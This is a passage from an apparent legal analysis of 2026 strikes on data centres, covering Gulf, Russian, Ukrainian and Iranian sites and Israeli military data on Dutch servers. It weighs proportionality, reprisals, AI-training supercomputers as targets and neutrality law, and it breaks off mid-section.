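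Being capable of military work should not be enough to make the campus a lawful target, although capability would be Iran's best argument. Every large AI data centre in the world has advanced chips that could do military work, so if capability were enough, an attacker could bomb any of them before it opened. A half-built military runway is different because its builders intend it for warplanes. Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that infrastructure such as data centres is a target.

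Iran would also have had to show a definite advantage. Under the American manual, the advantage need not be immediate, but it must be concrete. In April the campus was months from opening, and a ceasefire was in place by 9 April, when Small Wars Journal published *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Nobody could know whether the war would still be going on when the machines were ready, or whether American forces would need those particular machines.

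Zolfaghari made the threat conditional on the United States bombing a power plant, which weakens the case further. Any military advantage from destroying the campus would not have depended on such an attack. He appears to have been threatening retaliation, and the ICRC holds that civilian objects are protected against reprisals. Some states dispute how far that protection binds countries outside the protocol, but retaliation cannot turn a civilian building into a military objective.

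### Two views of a shared building

If American forces had been using part of one of the Amazon buildings to plan air raids, the whole building would have been a military objective under the prevailing view, because a drone or missile can't destroy one rack of servers and leave the rest intact. Lawyers disagree about how to count the harm to the civilian parts.

When the United States and Israel assess proportionality in attack, they leave out damage to the civilian parts of a building that is also used for military purposes, at least if the building is indivisible. Lattimer gives the example of the Jalaa building in Gaza, which housed news organisations and which Israel destroyed in 2021. Israel held that Hamas's use of part of the building had made all of it a military objective, so the loss of the civilian offices did not count. Under this view, harm to civilians in the building and damage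 to neighbouring buildings still count.

The ICRC accepts that the building is a target but counts the expected damage to its civilian parts as civilian harm. In a data centre, those parts would include servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. The attacker would also have to take feasible precautions to spare them.

The American and Israeli view is that every object is either military or civilian, so a military building cannot also be a civilian object whose loss counts in the proportionality assessment. Its weakness is that even a very small military use can exclude the loss of the whole building from that assessment. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that a limited military use should not strip an otherwise civilian object of all protection, and that its loss to civilians should count in the proportionality assessment.

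The argument is stronger for data centres, because an army can rent one machine in a building that serves thousands of other customers. The ICRC's approach would still let the attacker destroy the building if the military advantage were large enough. It would only require the attacker to consider what everyone else would lose, which is the purpose of the proportionality rule.

Moffett and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate, meaning that it is not aimed at a specific military objective or that the attacker cannot limit its effects. They rely on a rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* against using a cyber operation to attack a whole data centre in order to reach a few military servers when a more precise operation is possible. Their argument is strong for a campus with several buildings, only one of which does military work. It is weaker for a single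 building, because a missile aimed at a building that is itself a military objective has a specific target.

### An example with ten server halls

A hypothetical data centre has ten server halls, each containing equipment worth $100 million. One hall runs the software the enemy's air force uses to plan raids. The other nine serve shops, banks and a film studio. A missile would start a fire that destroyed all ten. The building is empty at night, so the attacker expects no deaths. The air force has a working copy of its software abroad, which would take over after 30 minutes.

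The attacker must first ask whether depriving the air force of the software for half an hour offers a definite advantage. It might if a raid is about to leave, but if the air force has no raid planned, the attacker gains nothing from the interruption and the attack is unlawful under any view of the law.

Assume that a raid is about to leave. On the American and Israeli view, the nine civilian halls do not count and there is no other expected harm to civilians, so the strike is proportionate however small the advantage. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must weigh $900 million of civilian equipment against a delay of 30 minutes, and the damage is probably excessive. Changing the facts changes the results:

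| Situation | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Copy takes over in 30 minutes; no deaths expected | Proportionate: no civilian harm counts | Probably excessive: nine halls for a 30-minute delay |
| No copy; air force loses the software for three weeks; no deaths expected | Proportionate: no civilian harm counts | Probably proportionate: nine halls for three weeks of weaker air raids |
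| Copy takes over in 30 minutes; one civilian hall runs hospital systems, and 20 patients are likely to die | Probably excessive: 20 deaths for a 30-minute delay | Probably excessive: 20 deaths and nine halls for a 30-minute delay |

The law has no formula for weighing money, lives and military advantage against each other, so commanders could disagree about less extreme figures. In the last case the two views give the same result because, as Klonowska and Schmitt explain, both count foreseeable deaths that a strike causes indirectly. The views differ most when a strike is very destructive but kills few people, which is quite likely with data centres because they need few staff.

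### Lost services and lost data

The best-documented civilian harm from the Amazon strikes was the loss of banking, payment and transport services. An attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm as well as the direct effects of the explosion. If a data centre's failure stops a hospital from treating patients, their deaths and injuries count.

It is less clear whether losing a service counts as harm when nobody is physically harmed. Klonowska and Schmitt call this unsettled, although lawyers agree that mere inconvenience does not count. In their example, people in Dubai who cannot access their bank accounts have suffered no relevant harm unless the outage leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Hathaway and colleagues would count it as harm in itself when civilians lose the use of an object.

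The physical test is easier for a commander to apply, but it treats a month without wages or payments as a mere inconvenience until somebody goes hungry or falls ill. It also works poorly in countries where people depend on electronic payments for food and medicine. A better rule would count the serious and lasting loss of an essential service. Some governments may accept this rule, but it is not yet settled law.

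Whichever test applies, the attacker has to know what the data centre does for civilians. Moffett and Travers point out that data centres may run software for transport, electricity and desalination plants, which turn seawater into drinking water. Disabling water supplies could break a separate rule protecting objects civilians need to survive.

Outsiders cannot easily learn which services depend on a particular building. The ICRC accepts that such information can be hard to obtain, but says an attacker must still take all feasible measures to get it before attacking. Public reports had already described outages at banks and payment companies before the later strikes in Bahrain, so Iran could foresee similar disruption, even if it could not have predicted the effects of the first strike in detail.

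#### Whether data is an object

Amazon has permanently lost some customers' data. The ruined servers are objects, but lawyers disagree about whether the data on them also is. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that it is not, because it is intangible. On that view, a wartime cyber operation could erase a company's records without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects, provided it caused no physical damage or other direct physical consequences. *Big Data and the Law of War* (Stephan, 2023) reports that a growing number of states and experts are willing to treat data as an object. In 2019, France's armed forces ministry said the law of armed conflict applied to cyber operations intended to damage the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data.

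The manual's view that data is not an object leads to the odd result that burning a paper land registry destroys a civilian object, while erasing the same registry from a server does not. But if all data were an object, deleting one trivial civilian file could count as an attack on a civilian object. A middle position would protect data whose loss causes serious harm, such as medical or property records.

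Whether data is an object affects how much civilian damage an attacker must count in a missile strike. If it is, the attacker would have to count the loss of irreplaceable civilian records under the ICRC's approach to shared buildings. Under the American and Israeli approach, the attacker could presumably leave out those records, along with the civilian servers.

Treating data as an object could also create new targets. UNIDIR raises the possibility that military data is itself a military objective, which an attacker could destroy by bombing the building that houses it. Destroying data would often be a poor reason for a strike, because armies usually keep more than one copy of data they need.

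### Narrower ways to attack

Even when a building is a lawful target, the attacker must take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest a cyber operation that blocks the enemy's access to its data or disables particular servers. If the military servers are in one part of the building and a weapon can destroy that part alone, the attacker should limit the strike to that part. These duties to spare the civilian parts follow from the ICRC's view. On the American and Israeli view, an attacker need not choose a narrower method to spare civilian servers in the same indivisible building.

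Feasible means practicable in the circumstances. American agencies repeatedly warned that Iranian hackers were targeting critical infrastructure, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). But finding and disabling one customer's machines inside Amazon's cloud is much harder than flying a drone into the roof. Iran would not have had to attempt an operation that was very likely to fail. A cyber operation may also spread, and one that disabled Amazon's own control software could affect more civilians than a fire in one building.

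Physical attacks can also be more or less destructive. Hathaway and colleagues cite the special bombs that the United States and NATO used in Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999 to knock out electricity temporarily without destroying power stations. Cutting a data centre's external cables could similarly interrupt military work without destroying the servers and their data. All the other customers would lose their connections too, but engineers can usually replace a cable much faster than a building full of servers.

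The attacker must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. An hour's warning would let the staff leave, but it would also give the military customer time to switch to a backup. An attacker that needs surprise may therefore be able to justify giving no warning, though it would still have to weigh the expected staff deaths against the military advantage.

### The duty to separate military computing

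Each side must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of the other side's attacks. If American forces were using the Amazon buildings, the United States should have considered whether it could run the software somewhere with fewer civilian customers. The UAE and Bahrain had a similar duty to protect civilians from military activities they knew about and could control.

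Moffett and Travers compare putting military software in a shared data centre to building a munitions factory in a residential area, and argue that states should physically separate military computing from civilian computing. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre. Klonowska and Schmitt write that when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Amazon also makes modular data centres for the Pentagon, and armed forces can install these away from civilian systems.

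Complete separation can be expensive, and an army might lose access to the best technology. Buzatu notes that commercial providers can often supply better computing than governments can build, and supply it faster. Israel has argued that large technology companies give it capabilities that state-owned data centres could not. If separation is not feasible, an army can at least avoid using buildings that also support hospitals or banks.

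Cloud companies usually use software to keep customers apart, controlling who can open which files and dividing one physical machine into several virtual ones. Hickey and colleagues call this logical separation. It stops a shop from reading an army's files, but it does not protect the shop's data when a missile hits the machine they share.

Better labelling might help some civilians. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable marker that would identify the systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations. An attacker that found the emblem in a data centre could no longer claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable. But the emblem would not show whether an army was using other servers in the same data centre.

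A defender's failure to separate military and civilian computing does not release the attacker from its duties. If it did, civilian customers would lose their protection because of another customer they had not chosen and probably did not know about. Separating the two also makes the military facility easier to identify as a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a data centre used solely or mainly for military work is targetable. Under the law of armed conflict, Iran would therefore have had a much better case for striking the Pentagon's dedicated data centres in Iowa and Virginia than for striking Amazon's commercial buildings in the Gulf.

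## Strikes on data centres in Russia, Ukraine and Iran, 2026

In the spring of 2026 the United States and Israel hit several data centres in Iran, and in September and October Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's. NBC News counted 27 attacks on data centres over the year. Unlike the Amazon buildings in the Gulf, these data centres were in countries already at war with the attacker, so the strikes raised no question about the rights of neutral states. The legal disputes are about how far a state already at war must justify each strike, whether it may retaliate in kind, and when machines that train AI models are military targets.

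### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government backup data centre in February 2022, but its attacks on commercial data centres became systematic only in September 2026. *«Скорбная Data»*, from the Russian news outlet RTVI, lists these attacks by date. The first attack hit a large Kyiv data centre run by BeMobile, whose customers moved most services to backup sites. On 23 September, strikes on two more centres in Kyiv left about 100,000 households with connection problems, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. Over the next four days, Russian forces hit Parkovy, reputedly the country's largest data centre, and sites belonging to Kyivstar, Datagroup, Vodafone and others. Cosmonova, a provider that Russia struck twice, said its data centre would not reopen.

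Russia's defence ministry said that several of these sites supplied communications and computing to Ukraine's armed forces. RTVI adds that Ukrainian data centres work with Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that processes battlefield intelligence and helps to pick targets. A building that ran Maven would be a military objective, but the article does not identify one. It also cites a data-centre employee who said Russia had attacked all of Ukraine's largest data centres. Size is not evidence of military use, so if Russia chose its targets by size, it did not make the assessment required for each building.

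A strike may have achieved little even where the army was a customer. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost, but only about 1 in 20 customers were affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* An army with similar backups would have lost as little.

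Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. A fire forced Yandex to suspend operations at Sasovo, which has tens of thousands of servers. On 8 October Yandex said it was still unclear whether it could restore the equipment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* lists Russian Railways, T-Bank, online retailers and several state news sites among those affected.

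Ukrainian drones then hit a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior bank official said the strike had not affected operations. Mint reports that the site was still under construction, which would make the official's claim plausible.

Russi writes in Politico that Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications. But an official familiar with the operation told her that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that they could carry out such attacks too. Joseph Jarnecki of the British defence institute RUSI thought the attacks probably broke the law of armed conflict.

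### American and Israeli strikes in Iran

According to Hickey and colleagues, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March in response to Iran's strikes on Amazon. Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, mentions only one Iranian data centre and attributes that attack to the United States. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, links the Tehran centres to the Revolutionary Guards. Because the Guards are part of Iran's armed forces, this link is better evidence than Iran had against Amazon. But the Guards also have large business interests, and a link through ownership would not show what the servers were doing.

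On 11 March a missile destroyed Sepah Bank's digital security centre in Tehran while the bank was processing soldiers' pay, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The bank's services had begun to fail the day before in an apparent cyber attack, according to the Jerusalem Post, so the missile did not cause all of the disruption.

On the night of 5 to 6 April, a strike damaged the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The data centre supports Iran's AI platform and thousands of other digital services, according to Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports Israel's explanation that Iran's army and the Revolutionary Guards used military infrastructure inside universities.

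The American and Israeli case for self-defence was weak. If it fails, all their strikes violated the UN Charter, including any that hit a military objective. Russia's strikes violated the Charter because they were part of an invasion that Russia had no right to begin. Ukraine is the only attacker here with a strong claim to self-defence.

### Necessity during a continuing war

The United States had to show that attacking particular Iranian oil platforms was necessary. It is disputed whether Ukraine must also show that its strike on Sasovo was necessary, because Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion at the time.

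Yoram Dinstein, whose argument about a continuing war also came up over Osirak, thought that the victim of an armed attack grave enough to justify full-scale war must satisfy necessity and proportionality only when it decides to fight. After that, in his view, it may keep fighting until it has defeated the enemy, and only the law of armed conflict limits its individual strikes. This has a practical advantage, because a commander whose country is bombarded daily can't prove that each raid on a bridge or fuel depot is a last resort.

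Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in the 1980s that the law of self-defence applies for as long as the fighting continues. The UN Charter permits force to stop an attack, so the force should not go beyond what that aim requires. Otherwise, one serious attack on a border region would entitle the victim to conquer its neighbour. Greenwood's position mainly restricts how widely, how intensely and how long the defender may fight, and does not require the defender to show that each missile was a last resort.

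The Oil Platforms judgment is closer to Greenwood's view, because the judges applied necessity to particular targets and proportionality to a whole operation. But the American raids followed single incidents at sea, so the judgment offers limited guidance on a war that has lasted more than four years.

Greenwood has the better argument, since the Charter contains an exception for defence and none for war in general, but the choice between the two views makes little difference at Sasovo. Under either view, while Russia occupies Ukrainian territory and fires missiles at Ukrainian cities, Ukraine may strike deep inside Russia without first asking Yandex to close an army account. If Russia withdrew its troops and stopped firing, Greenwood's view would require Ukraine to stop bombing Russian server halls, while Dinstein's would let it continue until the Russian army was no longer an effective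 threat.

The law of self-defence may also permit aims that the law of armed conflict excludes. Destroying the servers of Russia's banks might persuade its government to end the invasion sooner, and Ukraine could plausibly call that defensive. But under the law of armed conflict, a bank's servers do not become a military objective because attacking them might force an enemy to negotiate. An arbitration commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia suggested that effective pressure to end a war is a military advantage. Michael Schmitt rejects this in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, arguing that it would make the word "military" meaningless. The law of armed conflict therefore restricts Ukraine's choice of targets more than the law of self-defence does.

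### Retaliation and the ban on reprisals

President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine answers Russian attacks in "mirror-like fashion". A retaliatory motive does not make an attack on a military objective unlawful. If the Russian army was using Yandex's servers to plan operations, Ukraine could bomb them the day after Russia bombed a data centre in Kyiv, and could say openly that it was retaliating.

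If the servers were civilian, Ukraine would need a legal justification for attacking them, and Zelensky's statement suggests reprisal. In the law of armed conflict, a reprisal is a normally unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law. Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, which both Russia and Ukraine have joined, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully destroy a civilian data centre in Russia in reprisal, no matter how many Russia destroyed in Kyiv.

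This rule is hard on a country whose enemy ignores the law, because fear of retaliation may be all that would restrain that enemy. But reprisals mainly harm people who had no part in the original violation. They also tend to spread, since governments rarely agree on who broke the law first. Russia described its September targets as military, so it would not accept that Ukraine's October strikes were a response to a crime, and could treat them as a reason for more attacks.

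Zelensky's remark and the one to Politico are also some evidence of how Ukraine chose its targets. A planner who picks a data centre because the enemy has just hit one must still find out what is running there. But neither remark shows that Ukraine failed to check, and Ukraine also gave a military reason for the strikes.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, and the American government disputes that customary law forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The ICRC does not maintain that custom bans them completely. Schmitt nevertheless finds that custom imposes demanding conditions. A state must first:

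- demand that the enemy stop its violations;
- exhaust other ways of making it comply;
- warn of the reprisal and allow time to comply.

The reprisal must also be proportionate, and only very senior authorities may order it. Only the victim of the violation may carry it out, and only against the state responsible.

The bombing in Tehran on 5 March came three days after the second and third Amazon strikes, leaving little time for demands and warnings. The UAE and Bahrain were the clearest victims of those strikes. American ownership of the buildings probably did not give the United States a right of reprisal, and Israel had an even weaker claim to one. The United States and Israel therefore have to justify the Tehran strikes by showing that the data centres were military objectives.

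Iran faced the same limits when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, promised retribution for the bombing of Sepah Bank. Even if the bank's building was civilian and Iran had met every other condition, it could lawfully have taken reprisals only against the states that bombed the bank. Damaging an Amazon data centre in Bahrain would have punished a country that had not bombed it.

### Training AI models at Sasovo

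Sasovo reportedly housed two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. According to Tom's Hardware, both had trained AI models, including YandexGPT, Russia's leading language model. The third, Galushkin, is at Vladimir, which Ukraine also hit. As of 8 October, Yandex had not said whether the fire damaged the two machines at Sasovo.

Ukraine may have been aiming at the factory of Sasta, a machine-tool maker on whose grounds the data centre stands. Sasta's customers include Russian arms manufacturers. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether the factory or the data centre was the target. If it was the factory, the damage to the servers was incidental, but the strikes on two other Yandex sites make this less likely.

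If Ukraine did aim at the supercomputers, whether they qualified as military objectives under the two-part test depends on what they were used to train and for whom.

#### A civilian model

Machines that train an ordinary commercial chatbot are civilian, even though the army might adapt the chatbot later and the same chips could train software for drones. As with the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, the possibility of military use is not enough to make them military objectives. Under Schmitt's test, a reasonable commander must be able to conclude from the evidence that the enemy will in fact use the object for military purposes. A contract to deliver the finished model to the Russian army might be enough evidence. The reports on Sasovo mention no such contract and no military work on either supercomputer.

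#### A military model in training

If the army had instead commissioned a model that recognises Ukrainian vehicles in drone footage, the machines training it would resemble an arms factory, which an enemy may bomb before the tanks it makes reach the front. The model's contribution to military action would be clear enough if the army intended to use it in this war.

The advantage of destroying the machines is harder to assess because it depends on whether training can continue elsewhere. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one on other machines. Suppose the model needs three more weeks of training. If last night's checkpoint is in Moscow and equivalent machines are free there, a strike on Sasovo delays the army by perhaps a day or two. If Russia has no spare machines, the strike may delay the army by many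 months.

Sanctions make the long delay more plausible in Russia than in most countries. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, and Yandex can no longer upgrade its most powerful machine. An attacker would gain more from hitting both Sasovo and Vladimir than from hitting either alone, because together they held all three supercomputers. The attacker would still need evidence of military work at each site. Destroying the Galushkin supercomputer because the army might move its work there would be lawful only if the attacker had good reason to expect the move.

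#### A model already deployed elsewhere

Once the vehicle-recognition model is trained and copies are running on servers near the front, destroying the machines that trained it does not stop anyone from using it. The training site is then civilian again unless there is good evidence of further military use. If engineers retrain the model there every week on new footage, the site still contributes to military action, because a strike would affect what the drones can recognise the following week.

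The attacker's intelligence therefore has to be recent. An April report that the army was training a model at Sasovo would not justify a strike in October if the training had ended in June and the machines had returned to commercial use.

#### General-purpose models

Many AI models do not belong to just one of these categories, because a bank and an army can use the same model. A truck factory is a reasonable comparison. It is a military objective if it supplies trucks to the army, even if farms buy most of them, but not merely because the army could buy one. By the same reasoning, a data centre could become a target if it trains a general model for an army that has arranged to use the model in the war.

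This comparison could expose much of a country's AI industry to attack, since armies buy commercial models just as they buy commercial trucks. The main safeguard is the requirement that an attack offer a definite military advantage. Delaying a new model offers almost none if the army already has last year's version and the new one would only write its reports slightly better.

The Sharif University data centre supported a national AI platform, which shows only that its machines could do military work. Israel would have to show what Iran's forces were running or training there. If the Sberbank site was unfinished, it raises the same difficulty as Stargate.

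### Objects that sustain a war economy

A data centre that does no military work still helps to pay for a war, because its owner and customers pay taxes. The United States holds that an object can be a military objective if it contributes to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. The standard example is oil exports, which bring in money for weapons. Most states and commentators reject this view, because nearly every business in a country at war helps to finance the war.

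Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, defends the American view more carefully in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (Lieber Institute, 2026). He agrees that value to the economy is not enough to make an object a lawful target. He would ask whether the attacker can trace the revenue from a particular object to military operations. The head of Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining provide about 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget. Biggerstaff thinks this dependence makes it more likely that at least some export facilities have a provable link to the fighting.

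But a government that loses oil revenue can borrow, raise other taxes or cut pensions, so an attacker can rarely show which weapons the army will have to do without. That makes it hard to call the advantage definite, even when the government depends heavily on that revenue.

Yandex is less directly connected to the fighting than an oil terminal is. A shop rents Yandex's servers, sells goods and pays tax, and the government spends part of that tax on arms. Biggerstaff quotes a former Pentagon general counsel who accepted that each additional link in such a chain generally makes the military advantage less certain. So even the American view would do little to help Ukraine justify a strike at Sasovo without evidence of a much closer connection.

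Other Ukrainian strikes suggest that economic damage is one of Ukraine's aims. Between mid-July and late August 2026, Ukrainian drones hit more than twenty warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, in a campaign that Ukraine presented as "long-range sanctions". Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones. Davit Khachatryan, in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), replies that the law on targets applies to objects, not to companies as sanctions do. A warehouse that handles parts on their way to the army is a military objective, but one that stocks electronics anybody can order is not. Evidence about one warehouse also proves little about the company's roughly 200 other sites.

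Yandex's data centres need the same separate assessment. Three strikes on one company within weeks raise the suspicion that Ukraine targeted the company itself. The New York Times has described both sides' attacks on data centres as a new front in the economic war, according to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*. If the attacks had only an economic purpose, they were unlawful on the majority view.

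A cyber operation would have given Ukraine more legal freedom than bombing. In August its military intelligence service said it had disrupted Wildberries' payments and customer service. Khachatryan considers that this was not an attack in the legal sense, because it left the systems intact and the company restored them within days. On this reasoning, the ban on attacking civilian objects did not apply, and Ukraine could also hack Yandex to interrupt its commercial services for a few days, even though it could not lawfully bomb the same servers.

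Sepah Bank is a closer case than Yandex because its computers paid soldiers. Under the majority view, payroll would probably still count as finance, since troops can go on fighting when their wages are late. The American view is more favourable to the attacker, and the United States has defended attacks on an enemy's stores of cash. But the attacker would still need reason to expect that missed payments would weaken Iran's forces and that the bank could not pay the soldiers another way a few days later.

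### Servers that run propaganda bots

After the strikes on Yandex, users of the social network X reported a sharp fall in activity by automated accounts, including some that promoted Russia or the German far-right party AfD. Zelensky said the strikes had made social networks less "toxic". Russi reports that independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns.

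Proof of such an effect would not have made the data centres lawful targets. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, told Politico that using a data centre to run trolls or bots that interfere in foreign elections would not be enough to justify attacking it. Persuading German voters is not military action, and silencing the accounts that do it brings a political rather than military advantage. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2000 about NATO's bombing of Serbian state television. It thought stopping propaganda was unlikely to justify the attack by itself, but the station could be a target if it was part of the army's communications network.

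A server that runs bots can become a military objective if it also relays orders to drone crews. Sending Ukrainian soldiers false orders to retreat can also make it one, because deceiving enemy troops is part of the fighting. If servers only run bots, Ukraine could remotely delete the accounts and files on them, as the United States did to the Islamic State. Ukraine would not have the difficulty that the United States had with Germany, because Russia is the state attacking Ukraine.

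## Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands

The Israeli military rented computing on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, a country outside the war, whereas Russia and Ukraine bombed data centres on each other's territory. No state attacked the Dutch servers, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the service. The case raises the legal questions of what a host state must do when a military at war uses servers on its territory, and what that military's enemy may do if the host state does nothing.

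### What is known

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked documents suggesting that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, or about 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, so it is unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

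Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The army said it acted within international law and denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found. Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and said its terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). Its president, Brad Smith, then told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions for a unit within the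 ministry, including storage and AI services.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company announced the cut-off on 25 September 2025, though some accounts date it to October. The summary adds that the factual findings did not change when Microsoft's outside lawyers finished their work. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. The ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI, including translation, from Microsoft.

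Microsoft confirmed less than some reports suggest. It examined its own business records but did not open the ministry's files, and Smith's message does not name Unit 8200. DutchNews.nl's *Israel used Microsoft’s Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) says Smith admitted that the army had used the Middenmeer data centre, north of Amsterdam, for mass surveillance, but his message does not name a site or say where the AI services ran. Just Security mentions reports that the army ran an OpenAI language model on the Dutch infrastructure. It is therefore well established that the data was stored in the Netherlands, but the evidence that AI ran there is weaker.

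### Whether neutrality law applies

The Netherlands probably owed no duties under neutrality law while Israel was fighting Hamas, an armed group, in Gaza, because that law governs only wars between states. But Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 was between states. Nobody has published evidence that Israel used the servers in the Netherlands against Iran. Suppose, however, that Israeli officers had used them to store intercepted Iranian calls, translate the calls with AI and choose targets.

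The main treaty on neutrality in land warfare is the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*. Under Article 20, it applies only if every state in the war has joined it, so in most modern wars its rules bind only as customary law. *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict* says that nobody disputes the relevance of neutrality law to cyber conflict, but that the few states whose military manuals cover cyber warfare do not generally follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, so the *Tallinn Manual*'s rules on neutrality are a guide at most.

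### Articles 3, 8 and 9

Articles 3 and 5 require a neutral state to keep out radio stations that an army sets up to communicate with its forces, except those built before the war and open for public messages. Article 8 lets the neutral state allow an army to use telegraph, telephone and radio equipment owned by the state or by private companies.

A Microsoft data centre looks much more like the equipment in Article 8 than the equipment in Article 3, because a private company built it and sells space in it to the public. Iran's best reply would be that the relevant installation is only the part of the building the army used. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft agreed to develop a customised, segregated area of Azure for Unit 8200, and its engineers worked with the unit daily. The public could not use that area. But the wording of Article 3 does not quite cover it, because Microsoft built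 it, not Israel, and an archive of recordings is not obviously a means of communicating with troops.

Article 3 fits a military relay station better than a commercial cloud. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restraint Becomes Complicity* (2026) argues that Germany would violate neutrality law if it let American forces relay data through Ramstein Air Base to control drones striking Iran. The article's summary of Article 3 omits the exemption for stations open to public messages. That exemption matters a great deal for a commercial cloud but not for Ramstein, which is a closed military base.

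Under Article 9, a neutral state that restricts the services in Article 8 must treat both sides alike and make sure that the companies that own the equipment do the same. American sanctions would stop Microsoft from selling cloud services to Iran's army, so Iran could argue that the Netherlands had to make Microsoft serve both armies or neither.

The Netherlands could answer that it had imposed no restriction itself, and that Article 9 names only telegraph, telephone and radio equipment. In a separate dispute over American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the government told the Dutch lower house that American companies must decide for themselves how to handle their own country's sanctions law. The same answer would not satisfy Article 9, which requires the neutral state to supervise the companies. If Article 9 extends to cloud services, a state that hosts a data centre serving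 only one side's army is in breach, even if renting out the servers is otherwise allowed. Microsoft's 2025 decision does not create this problem, because the company says its ban on mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country.

### Carrying messages or housing a base

The term "base of operations" comes from the convention on naval war, which forbids the use of neutral ports and waters as a base. The convention on land war does not use the term, but lawyers apply the same idea on land to distinguish services that a neutral country may sell to an army from military activity that it must not allow on its territory.

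Rented computing is arguably a permitted service because it resembles what telegraph companies did in 1907. They carried coded military orders without reading them, much as Microsoft stores files without opening them. Article 7 also lets companies in a neutral country export weapons and "anything which can be of use to an army". It would seem odd if a Dutch firm could sell Israel hard drives but not rent them out. Under Article 18, a person from a neutral country generally does not lose neutral status by supplying one side. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise accepts that armies may use public networks such as the internet, even where parts of the network are on neutral territory.

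The opposing argument is that telegrams and exported weapons leave the neutral country, the telegrams within seconds, and the enemy can then destroy the weapons on the battlefield. An archive on a rented server stays on territory that the enemy may not enter, and officers return to it every day. An army that keeps its intelligence files there gets the protection of neutral soil without giving up anything in return, which the rules against military bases are meant to prevent.

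AI inference is harder to describe as carrying messages, because it produces output the sender did not write. A model that turns thousands of intercepted calls into a list of suspected missile sites does work that intelligence officers would otherwise do at headquarters. An army that uses a model on servers in Middenmeer to choose targets is doing more than sending data through Dutch cables. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) treats operations from neutral infrastructure separately from operations that only pass through it.

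But much inference is an ordinary commercial service. A Dutch translation agency would not become a military base by translating a document for a foreign army, and neither should a data centre that runs a model to translate the same document. The better test is how directly the fighting depends on the machine. Backup copies and routine translation belong with the services in Articles 7 and 8. Software that picks targets during an air raid and servers from which the army launches cyber attacks are closer to a base. A searchable archive of intercepted calls lies between these cases, and the 1907 text does not settle how to classify it.

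### What the Dutch government could know and stop

Even if the servers amounted to a base, the Netherlands would be at fault only if it allowed this. Rule 152 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says a neutral state may not "knowingly" let an army exercise belligerent rights from computers on its territory.

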